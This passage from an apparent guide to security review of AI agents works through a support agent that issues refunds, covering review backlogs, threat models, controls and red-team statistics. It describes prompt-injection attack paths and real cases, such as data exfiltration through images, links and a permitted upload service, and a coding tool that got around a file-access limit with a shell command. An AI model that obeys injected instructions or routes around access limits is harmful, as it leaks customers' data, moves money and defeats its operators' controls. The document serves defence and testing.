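The code around the model can change even faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells customer support software, some of it with AI features, so it is somewhat like the firm in the example. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally checks before it is merged.

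The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, more than double the 21.2 a month in early 2025. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI tools increased pull requests per developer by about 46%, and they attribute the rest of the rise to wider changes at the company. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took on more of the work, checking 84% of pull requests, up from 19%.

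Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that obvious bugs did not become more common. This is weak evidence about security, because a missing access check can go unnoticed for months. The study by He and colleagues covered code review, only one part of a security review, at a company that did not limit spending on AI tools. They treat their estimates as an upper bound.

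Other organisations may not have gone so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific contributors probably explain it. Human review of the remaining pull requests held steady at about 80%.

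A survey by Aikido Security, which sells tools for security checks, found that these checks lag behind releases. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* reports that three quarters of those polled make significant changes to live products at least weekly, but only two in ten validate security that often. Half said test findings are out of date by the time they see them.

### How long security work delays a release

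Most of the figures on delay come from companies that sell products meant to reduce it. In July 2026, the data-protection company Protegrity published a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 82.9% of the organisations surveyed had seen security or compliance reviews delay AI projects before production, and 81.6% had deployed AI in a reduced form because of security concerns, for example with less autonomy or less access to data. In Aikido's survey, 76% had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects within a year. Apono, which sells access management, surveyed 250 senior security professionals in December 2025, and SecurityBrief reports that most were slowing projects that involve agents.

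Estimates of the delay range from days to months. NetFoundry's *The Real Reason for AI Deployment Delays* reports an average of eight days between requesting a network or firewall change and carrying it out, and 54% of organisations reported a week or more. The respondents were 200 security and technology leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees, according to NetFoundry's *2026 State of Secure AI Access* (2026). NetFoundry sells a product that it says removes the need for firewall changes. AvePoint's *AI Report eBook 2026* (2026) gives an average delay of six months, but that figure covers problems with data, governance and control in general. AvePoint sells data-governance software. Neither company measured how long a security review takes, so the software firm can't use either figure to plan one.

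A delay can also mean the review worked. If a reviewer finds the refund limit in the system prompt, the shop might launch the agent with order lookup alone and add refunds a month later, once the payment service enforces the limit. Protegrity's survey would count that project as both delayed and reduced. A request that sits unread in a queue is more wasteful, but the headline percentages don't separate the two cases.

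The complaint also predates agents. *Only 24% of organizations are 'very confident' in their AI policies* (Security Magazine, October 2024) reported another Black Duck survey in which 61% said security testing moderately or severely slowed software development.

Managers seem to want reviews that are both faster and better. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies by the research firm Vanson Bourne. Of the respondents, 87% said AI projects need faster authorisation, and 91% of that group said approval, monitoring and control need to be more effective. About 79% of all respondents therefore want both, which is hard to deliver with the same number of reviewers unless some products get less attention.

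### A month with two reviewers

The software firm's two reviewers have 40 working days between them each month, and a full review takes one reviewer 5 days. Full reviews of all 12 monthly releases would take 60 days, so the reviewers finish 8 and the backlog grows by 4 a month. After six months, 24 releases are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait three months for its review to start. By then, a newer version of its model may well be out.

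If the firm sorts its releases, it might give 4 of them full reviews and 8 of them one-day reviews. The full reviews take 20 days in total and the short ones take 8, so the reviewers have no backlog and 12 days left for repeat reviews.

If a one-day review shows that a product needs a full one, the review takes 4 more days, so three such cases in a month use up the 12 days in reserve. Repeat reviews also take more time as more products go live. Suppose all 4 of the high-risk releases each month are new products, and each needs a one-day repeat review every two months because its model has changed. After six months the firm has 24 of these products, and their repeat reviews take 12 days a month, which is the whole reserve. From the seventh month it has to hire another reviewer, automate some of the repeats, retire products or change models less often.

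Sorting also means the worst mistakes are likely to be in the 8 releases that got a day each. The complaint summariser in the table above could easily end up there, because a hurried product team would describe it as an internal tool. An attacker could then write a complaint containing instructions to forward a staff mailbox, and no reviewer would have tried that attack.

Some risks don't appear on any single product's intake form. A harmless-looking tool might copy customers' delivery notes into the order records. The support agent reads those records and may treat them as the shop's own data, so an attacker can reach the agent through a product that passed a one-day review. Intake questions should therefore cover where a product's output goes as well as what it reads.

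The firm could check its sorting by giving one of the 8 releases, chosen at random, a full review each month, which would take 4 extra days. This check is fairly weak, because if one release in 8 is in the wrong group, six months of samples would have about a 55% chance of including at least one such release. Comparing every product's permissions with its intake form would probably find more mistakes with less work.

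### Who does the reviewing

A central security team, like the one Microsoft set up for its Final Security Review, can apply the same standard to every product and doesn't report to the manager who wants to launch. It is also in the best position to notice when one product's output becomes another's input. Its weakness is that releases wait in a single queue, as in the example above.

Reviewers placed in product teams hear about a new refund tool when someone first suggests it, while the design is still easy to change. They know the product well, but they may find it awkward to delay colleagues' work. This arrangement is also hard to staff. If the firm has six product teams and two reviewers, four teams have no reviewer, and a reviewer in a quiet team can't easily help a busy one.

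Automated checks with escalation run on every release and pass doubtful cases to a person. For the support agent, the release system could block any product without an inventory entry, compare the model version, tools and permissions with those in the last sign-off, and rerun known attacks. It could then send any difference or failure to a reviewer. This suits repeat reviews, because a program can detect most of the changes that should reopen a review. A person still has to decide whether €200 is an acceptable loss and think of attacks that aren't on the list.

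There is little direct evidence on which arrangement makes products safer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automation kept changes moving, but people reviewed fewer of them closely. Some companies have become more cautious about letting automated checks decide alone. In VentureBeat's August survey, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they allow certain changes to live systems on automated evaluation alone, or plan to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). A fall that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered.

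The software firm would probably do best with a mix of approaches. Its two reviewers could stay in a central team and handle the 4 high-risk releases, a trained developer in each product team could complete the intake form, and automated checks could detect changes to live products.

### How products get past the review

Some products never reach the inventory. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems, although most knew they needed approval. Many of these cases are probably people using a chatbot rather than companies releasing a product, but the security problem can be similar. For example, a shop employee might connect an unreviewed AI tool to the customer mailbox, where it reads emails from strangers.

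Slow reviews make this worse. Markovic reports that some of the organisations AWS interviewed still apply reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. The software firm's three-month queue would therefore delay releases and also lead product teams to avoid the reviewers. A one-day review for simple products gives them less reason to do so.

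Other teams ask for a review only days before launch. Microsoft advises holding the final review weeks ahead, which leaves time to fix any problems. If the reviewer discovers two days before launch that the refund limit exists only in the system prompt, moving it requires work from whoever runs the payment service. By then, the shop may have announced the agent and reassigned its staff. It can still launch the agent without refunds if the developer built it so that someone can switch off the refund tool. Teams that request a review at the planning stage avoid most of these problems because they can book it before promising anyone a launch date.

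Pilots are harder to identify for review because they may have no launch date. In a survey of 919 senior leaders by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, around half of the projects involving agents were still pilots or proofs of concept (Williams, 2026, *Security fears keep half of agentic AI stuck in pilots*). A shop might start the support agent with 50 customers and have an employee approve every refund. The trial goes well, so the shop lets in more customers until the employee can't keep up and someone turns off approval for small refunds. The agent is now a live product that pays those refunds without approval, although nobody decided to release it.

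In the survey that accompanies Nandakumara's comments in Help Net Security, 62% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Nandakumara says organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

An expiry date on the pilot's credentials would force the decision. The support agent's access to the payment service could end after 60 days unless a named person signs off on a live release, and the shop would notice when refunds stopped. The expiry date would also end access for pilots that everyone has forgotten. In a survey EMA ran with Cequence, a security vendor, organisations had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. Many of those agents had real access to company systems, and Global Security Mag's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't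 Over-Provisioned* reports that their credentials were still live.

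## Modelling the threats and choosing the controls

The support agent needs a full review, so the reviewer has five days. The threat model comes first because the tests and the choice of controls both depend on it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends tracing the path from untrusted text to an action with consequences, then finding the independent limit on that action. OpenAI sells agents and has a reason to present their risks as manageable, but the method is ordinary threat modelling and works for other vendors' products too.

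### A threat model of the support agent

The reviewer starts by drawing how data moves. A customer's email arrives in the shop's mailbox. The agent's program collects it, adds the system prompt and the order records, and sends the combined text to the model vendor. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. The program then passes lookups to the order database, refunds to the payment service and replies to the mail server. The reviewer should label each arrow with the account that the program uses there.

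The step that assembles the prompt should have its own box in the diagram. Microsoft treats this step as a security boundary and reports that many teams see AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries. At the shop, the developer may assume that the order database checks who is making a request, while whoever runs the database assumes the agent does.

Next, the reviewer marks every place where outsiders' text enters. The email is an obvious one, including its subject line and attachments. The order record is easier to miss, because customers type the delivery notes and gift messages themselves. Researchers at Noma Security used a similar entry point to attack Salesforce's AI agent, as Willison describes on his blog. They put instructions into a public web form for sales enquiries, and the text stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent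 about that enquiry. The agent then wrote customers' email addresses into the web address of an image, and loading the image sent them to the researchers. On a diagram of that product, the reviewer would mark the web form, where the untrusted text enters before the employee types anything.

The reviewer then lists what the agent can read and do. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst result an agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make a decision. With a €200 limit on each refund but no limit on the total, the support agent's maximum completed effect is to pay out the whole balance of the payment account. If the agent can also choose which bank account receives the money, it can pay people who have never bought anything from the shop.

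With the drawing and the list, the reviewer can write out attack paths, each running from an attacker to a loss.

| Attack path | Harm | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's email claims that staff have approved a refund, and the agent pays it | Up to €200 each time, with no limit on the total | Easy. It takes one email, and the reply shows whether it worked |
| An email asks for other people's orders, and the agent puts them in its reply | Names, addresses and purchases | Easy if the lookup accepts any order number |
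| Someone sends a gift with instructions in the delivery note, which the agent reads when the recipient writes in | The recipient's data, if the reply can load an outside image | Harder. The attacker has to pay for an order and wait |
| An intruder copies the key to the agent's account and calls the payment service directly | Everything the account may do | Hard from outside, easier for an employee or a supplier |
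| The provider of an outside tool rewrites its description to steer the agent | Every conversation until somebody notices | Hard. The attacker has to be, or break into, a supplier |
| An attacker poisons the vendor's training data | Whatever behaviour the attacker manages to plant | Very hard for someone whose aim is €200 |

The two easy paths belong at the top. Leaking other people's orders should probably rank above the refund, because the shop can absorb a €200 loss but can't take back an address once a stranger has it. The stolen key is harder to get, but it gives access to the same money without manipulating the model, so it comes next. OpenAI also includes failures without an attacker, such as an agent that keeps repeating an action. A support agent that misreads its records and refunds the same parcel every hour would cost the shop as much money as a theft.

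### How much access attackers have

The ease of an attack is harder to judge than its harm, and academic papers can mislead a reviewer who takes their attacks at face value. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the six most studied attacks on AI with how 271 practitioners said they used AI. The practitioners reported in an anonymous questionnaire between April and July 2023, among other things, whether outsiders could reach the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model's weights.

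| Attack | What the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, to make a model less accurate | Access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor, to plant a response to a trigger | Access to the training data, and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, to get an altered input misjudged, with the weights in hand | The weights, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
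| Evasion without the weights | A way to submit inputs, usually with sight of the outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing, to copy a model by questioning it | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference, to learn whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference, to learn sensitive traits of the training data | The weights | 4.8% |

All six attacks were therefore possible against some respondents' systems, but researchers often assumed more access than an attacker would usually have. Of 16 poisoning papers in one survey of the field, 13 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. At most about a tenth of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. In most of the model-stealing papers, the attack needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, and about 12% of respondents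 allowed a number in that range. Others allowed fewer than 100 queries or none, and 15.5% set no limit, which would allow even the attacks that need the most queries.

The figures for training data probably understate the danger. Nearly half of the respondents took a model from a third party and trained it further, so an attacker could have tampered with the model before they received it. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about. Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how much respondents knew about AI security and how much access their systems gave outsiders, which suggests that other considerations usually determine that access.

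This gives the shop a reason to rank attacks by the access they need before considering how alarming they sound. Customers can't alter the vendor's training data, so poisoning stays at the bottom of the table. It would move up if the developer trained the model further on past customer emails, because customers would then be writing part of the training data. An attacker among them would control only a small share of that data, which is the case Grosse and colleagues want researchers to study more.

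The survey is less useful for agents. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey largely leaves out companies that, like the shop, use a model somebody else trained. Its categories also suit models that return an answer better than agents, which act on what they read.

Prompt injection needs very little access. The refund attack requires only the access outsiders had in the survey's most common arrangement, which let them submit inputs and see outputs but reach nothing else. Another 7.4% of respondents accepted inputs from outsiders but did not show them the outputs. That would make it harder to copy a model, but an attacker seeking a refund could still check whether the attack worked by looking at their bank balance.

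A quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access of any kind, which was fairly reassuring in 2023. The complaint summariser for staff would fit that answer too, even though it reads text written by customers. For an agent, the reviewer has to check who can log in and trace where the text it reads comes from.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

Writing out attack paths takes time, and reviewers can easily miss one. Two short tests identify the combinations of features that make prompt injection most damaging.

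In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An injected instruction can then make the agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker. The agent can send data out by loading an image or offering a link for the user to click.

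The support agent has all three features, since it reads order records, takes emails from anyone and writes replies. Willison argues that the only safe course is to remove one of them, and elsewhere he recommends removing the ability to send data out because that is usually easiest. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, takes this approach by restricting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but an injected instruction can still distort an answer.

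The way out for data is harder to close at the shop, because the attacker is often the person who wrote the email and the agent exists to reply to that person. It works better to limit the private data the agent can reach. The order database could release only the orders of the customer whose email the agent is handling, so an attacker who fooled the agent would get back only their own purchases. Sender addresses can be forged, so the customer would have to log in before the agent discussed an order. This limit would not stop the gift attack, in which the model reads the attacker's note alongside the recipient's own data. That attack still depends on the way out, which the shop could close by stripping images and outside links from replies.

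None of this protects the refunds. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that his test covers only data theft and that an agent can do other damage.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to such damage. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
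- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

A session here lasts as long as the model keeps the same context. If a task needs all three properties, Meta calls for a person to approve the agent's actions, or for "another reliable means of validation". The rule is meant to apply until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

The support agent has all three of these properties too, so the shop could remove or limit one of them.

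| Property the shop limits | How the agent would work | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It answers only senders whom the shop trusts | Nearly all its customers |
| Sensitive access | It answers general questions about delivery and returns, and passes the rest to staff | Order lookups and refunds |
| Changes and outside messages | It looks up the order and drafts a reply and a refund, which an employee sends | Staff time on every email |

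Drafting is closest to Meta's example of a travel assistant, where the user confirms every booking and payment. It is a sensible way to run the pilot, but it saves the shop less work than the shop had hoped.

Automated checks could save more. Before paying, the payment service could check that the order exists, that the carrier has marked the parcel as lost, that nobody has already refunded the order and that the money will go back to the card used to pay. An email can't change any of those facts, so it matters much less if the model gets them wrong.

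The developer could also split the work between two sessions. In the first, a model with no tools reads the email and passes on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The model in the second session has the tools but never sees the customer's words. An attacker could still get the first model to select the wrong reason, so the developer would have to keep the payment service's checks.

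Shortly after praising the rule, Willison added a correction to *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as safe, but he pointed out that it can do harm even without private data. For example, if an agent reads public comments and edits the shop's product pages, a comment could get it to change every price to €1. Meta says that its rule doesn't replace giving an agent the least access it needs, and that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes.

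Both tests give a yes or no answer, which is the same whether the limit is €5 or €200. They are good for finding the feature that needs attention, but how tight the limit should be depends on the threat model and the shop's accounts.

### Instructions and limits

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the system prompt, such as "never reveal one customer's order to another". This helps because most customers aren't attackers, and a clear instruction makes an honest mistake less likely. But OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense", even though it builds its models to follow them.

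An attacker's email can override that sentence or a refund limit in the system prompt, but it can't change a rule in the payment service, however it is worded. OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it is meant to prevent.

A limit written in code can still fail if it is enforced too far from the action it is meant to control. Google's coding tool Antigravity refused to open certain files that might contain passwords. According to Willison, the restriction applied to the model's file-reading tools, and the model got around this by reading a protected file with a general system command. The shop would make the same mistake if it checked the amount inside the agent's refund tool while the agent's account could still call the payment service by another route.

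Limits outside the model also fail when the rule has a gap. Anthropic's Claude could open a web address only if the user had typed it or a search had returned it. This stopped attackers from having it visit an address containing stolen data. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got the model to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic closed the gap by removing Claude's ability to follow such links.

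### What each control stops, costs and misses

| Control | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions enforced outside the model | Any lookup or payment that breaks the rule, whatever the email says | Changes to the order database and payment service, and some honest requests refused | The rule has a gap, such as a limit on each refund but not on the total |
| A separate identity for the agent | Use of an employee's wider access, and confusion over who did what | Accounts and short-lived credentials to manage | The account has too many permissions, or somebody copies its key |
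| Human approval | Actions that a person can recognise as wrong | Staff time and slower replies | People approve out of habit |
| Input and output filters | Known or clumsy attacks, and forbidden content in replies | Some honest emails blocked | An attacker rewords the message until it gets through |
| Isolation | Spread to other systems, or from one customer's conversation to another's | Set-up work, and an agent that can't draw on other conversations | A permitted connection also works as a way out |
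| Logging | Nothing directly, but staff can notice an attack sooner | Storage, and more personal data to protect | Nobody reads the log |
| A means of shutting the agent off | Further harm once somebody has noticed | Customers wait for staff | Credentials or queued payments outlast the agent |

Human approval is the most highly regarded of these controls, but it has some of the worst measured results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session with one clearly dangerous command among the requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the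 session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a decision to replace most approval requests with that classifier. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a shop employee may be more careful with the shop's money. The decline over a session is still believable, and it matters for any design that has someone click through a hundred refunds a day. Willison accepts that constant requests wear people down, but he notes that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

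Approval seems to work better when people are asked less often and about something larger. The same users reject 3% of the agent's permission requests but 39% of its plans. If the payment service settles straightforward refunds by rule, an employee might have five unusual ones to judge instead of a hundred. The approval screen should show the order, the amount and the carrier's record rather than a summary written by the agent, because an attacker who has fooled the agent has also influenced its summary. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

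Filters don't tire, but an attacker can practise against them. Suppose a filter catches 95% of injected emails and an attacker sends 20 different versions. If each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker who learns from each failure would do better. Researchers who adapted their attacks like this got past most of the published defences they tried. Willison regards 95% as a failing grade in web security for much the same reason.

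But the attacker in this example has also sent about 19 emails that the filter caught. If the shop blocks a sender after the third, the chance of success falls to roughly 14%, at least until the attacker opens another account. David C similarly argues that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls in the logs may be an early sign of one. Filters are therefore worth having as an alarm and as an obstacle to casual abuse. A filter on replies can also enforce fixed rules, such as removing every image and outside link, without having to recognise an attack.

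Giving the agent a separate identity makes several other controls possible. OpenAI advises against giving agents shared or long-lived passwords and prefers credentials that expire quickly and cover one task. For each email, the support agent could receive a credential that opens only that customer's orders. The payment service can also apply stricter rules to the agent than to staff, and the shop can cut off the agent without locking out an employee. These controls don't stop the agent from misusing the access it has been given.

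Isolation limits where an attack can spread. The support agent's server only has to connect to the mail server, the order database, the payment service and the model vendor, so the network can be set to block all other connections. An attacker may still be able to send data out through a permitted address. Researchers got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, through Anthropic's own service, which was on the list of permitted addresses. They injected instructions that included a key to their own Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the files to that account.

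A useful log connects the email, the agent's request, the payment service's decision and the money that moved. OpenAI also wants it to record who started the task and who approved it, and to include as little sensitive content as possible. David C suggests that companies may need to keep the model's full input and output. The full text would make a strange refund easier to investigate, but the shop would then have a second copy of its customers' emails to protect. Keeping the text for a few weeks and the payment records for longer would be a reasonable compromise.

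Shutting off an agent requires stopping the program and also cancelling the credentials it has obtained, which stay valid after the program stops. Cancelling the credentials alone doesn't stop work already under way. The shop would need to stop the agent, disable its account at the payment service, look for refunds still waiting to go out, and have staff answer the emails. The delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers found they could get it to swear at them. The incident caused DPD some embarrassment, but a chatbot that only talks is easier to switch off than an agent with payments in progress.

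### Controls for the support agent

Some controls cover more attack paths than others. A filter on incoming email helps only against injection. Rules in the payment service also apply to a thief who has copied the agent's key and to an agent that malfunctions on its own, so they are the best use of the developer's time. Restricting access in the order database to the records of the customer in the conversation is a close second, because it addresses the top-ranked leak.

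The shop could then let the agent pay refunds of up to €200 without approval if the carrier has marked the parcel as lost and the money goes back to the original card. An employee would have to approve any other refund. The payment service would also cap the agent's refunds at €1,000 in any 24 hours. Dishonest customers could still claim for parcels that the carrier marked as lost but actually delivered, but they can already do this when human staff handle refunds.

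The shop can use the daily total to estimate its residual risk. If an employee reads the refund log every weekday morning, the longest gap runs from Friday to Monday, and an attack that gets past every other check could cost about €3,000 before anyone sees it. That estimate depends on the payment service counting refunds correctly, even when 50 requests arrive in the same second.

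## Testing the product before release

A tester can check the €1,000 daily cap without using the model, by sending 50 refund requests at once to a test copy of the payment service and adding up what it pays. If the total is over the cap, the developer has a bug to fix.

Tests with definite answers should come first. Most take little effort, and their results affect which other tests are worth running. A tester who spends a day writing emails to trick the agent learns little if the agent's account can already read every order in the database.

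### Six tests in order

| Test | Input | Output | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and access checks | The threat model, the agent's credentials and the product's settings | A pass or fail for each permission and limit | A rule that works as written but has a gap |
| Dependency and secret scanning | The code, the list of libraries and the system prompt | Libraries with known flaws, and passwords left in the text | Flaws that nobody has published, and mistakes in the product's own logic |
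| Penetration testing | A running copy of the product and an agreed scope | Break-ins, with the steps to repeat them | Most of what depends on how the model reads language |
| Automated prompt-injection suite | A library of attacks and a program that scores the results | An attack success rate | Attacks outside the library, and results that the program scores wrongly |
| Manual red teaming | Skilled people, the threat model and time | Attacks that combine several weaknesses | Whatever the testers don't think of |
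| Outside testing | A contract, access and a test environment | A report from people who didn't build the product | Whatever the contract leaves out |

To check access, the reviewer uses the agent's own credentials to try actions the threat model rules out, such as a refund of €201, a refund to a different card or a lookup of a stranger's order. Each attempt takes a few minutes. The reviewer should also compare the test copy's settings with the live product's, since a limit set only in the test copy won't apply after release. These checks would have missed the flaw in the shop's original limit, which capped each refund but not the total.

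Dependency scanners compare a product's libraries with public lists of vulnerabilities, and secret scanners look for text that resembles a password or key. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing product at Microsoft that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media library. An attacker could upload a malicious video and potentially reach internal systems through it. The product team updated the library and cut it off from the network. A dependency scanner could have found the old version without anyone testing the model. The support agent is similarly exposed if it opens customers' photos of damaged parcels.

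Penetration testers attack the running product as they would any online service. They would try the 50 simultaneous refunds and check whether changing the number in a lookup brings up somebody else's order. They may never write to the agent as a customer would, so the next test covers that.

An automated suite sends the agent hundreds of hostile emails and counts how many succeed. The count depends on accurate scoring. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a suite that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. According to the paper, simple scorers of this kind catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 20 of 1,000 test emails succeeded, such a scorer would flag 18 of them and 294 of the other 980, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

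The problem remains when another language model is the judge. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that the uncertainty in such a judge's verdicts depends mainly on the type of attack and much less on the model under test. A difference in success rate between two types of attack may therefore come from the judge. For the shop's refunds, the payment service's log is a better scorer because it records whether money moved.

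The suite's library of techniques matters as much as its scorer. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that a test that leaves out a whole technique can make a product look more robust than it is, however thoroughly it tries the others.

In manual red teaming, people act as attackers and follow up whatever looks promising. Companies use the term loosely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed recent cases and research and concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". If a vendor says it has red-teamed the support agent, the shop should ask who did the testing, how long they spent, what access they had and what they found.

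Outside testers have no stake in the launch date, but they often have little time. Irregular, the security firm that worked on *AI Security Priorities*, tests frontier models before release. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the firm's usual turnaround as 48 to 72 hours. A company that buys its agent can at least ask for the developer's latest outside report, but few buyers seem to insist on one. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, found that 86% of organisations deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing (cited in Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*).

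### Red teaming at Microsoft

Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to the red team that Microsoft set up in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. It starts each operation from a plausible harm and works back to the ways an attacker might cause it. The team reports the problems it finds and leaves the fixes to the product teams.

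Its most useful finding for an ordinary company is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Academic researchers have worked extensively on attacks that need full access to a model's internals, but Microsoft's testers mostly wrote their prompts by hand and combined weaknesses in different parts of a product. In one operation, they began with a few injected instructions and went on to run code and extract users' private data. Testing only the model or only the surrounding software would have missed this attack.

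The testers also found that one model resisted harmful requests in text but often complied when similar requests came in an image, so the shop should test every kind of input the agent accepts, including photos of damaged parcels. In another family of models, the larger versions were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also have made them easier to manipulate. This is another reason to repeat the tests after a model upgrade.

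Microsoft's team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that generates attacks, runs them and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it lets them test far more than they could by hand, but they still rely on people to choose the risks, design attacks on whole systems and judge answers on specialised subjects.

The study doesn't include success rates, so a reviewer can't use it to estimate how likely any of these flaws is in another product. It is also a company's account of its own work. Of its five detailed cases, only the FFmpeg flaw is a conventional security problem, and the other four concern harmful or biased output. The study is good evidence that old and new weaknesses turn up together in real products, and a reviewer can use it to decide what to look for.

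### What 300 failed attacks prove

If the automated suite sends 300 injected emails and none succeeds, the attack success rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound.

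If an attack's true success rate is at the 1% bound, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If 3,000 independent attempts all fail in testing, the bound drops to about 0.1%, and the attacker's chance over 100 tries at that rate drops to about 10%. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

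*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines which claims a clean test result can support by comparing a product that fails at some rate with one that fails half as often. With 520 test prompts and a failure rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Below a failure rate of about 0.13%, the single failure is stronger evidence, and the clean result soon provides almost none. For rare but severe harms, such as a leak of the whole customer database, the shop would learn more from checking the agent's permissions than from sending more test emails.

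All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what the product will face. Three hundred rewordings of one email aren't independent, because a model that resists the idea will probably resist most of the rewordings too. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats each campaign as one trial, in which the attacker can adapt within a fixed budget. If the tester's 300 emails formed 30 separate campaigns of 10 emails each, the shop has 30 trials. The upper bound is then about 10% per campaign, and it applies only to attackers who give up after 10 emails.

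A few good trials can still provide a lot of evidence. In one of Kaur's examples, a skilled campaign breaks a weak product 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. One failed campaign is then about as much evidence of strength as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test for a harm with a 0.1% failure rate. The percentages are invented, and Kaur works at the research arm of a security company, but the reasoning is sound. It also explains why a red team that breaks every product can't distinguish strong products from weak ones, because its campaigns succeed equally often against both.

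### Attackers who adapt

If an attacker reads each reply before writing the next email, the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. At a constant 1%, 100 attempts would bring in one €200 refund on average. But an attacker who finds wording that works on the 40th attempt may be able to reuse it for the other 60, and only the payment service's rules then limit the loss.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had a second model try to extract them. The second model sent 10 prompts a round and used the replies to improve the next 10. The researchers tested nine set-ups, from no defence to several defences combined.

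After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, none of the defended chatbots had been fully compromised, although most had begun to leak. A reviewer who stopped there could have reported an upper bound of 1.2% on full compromise. When the campaigns continued, all five single defences that relied on a model broke, the first in round 39 (after roughly 390 attempts) and the last in round 277 (roughly 2,770). Leaks typically stayed minor for a long time and then became critical in a single round, so the early results gave little warning.

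The 1.2% bound was correct, but it is very little evidence of how well a defence would withstand a persistent attacker. At that rate, anyone who made 3,000 attempts would almost certainly get in.

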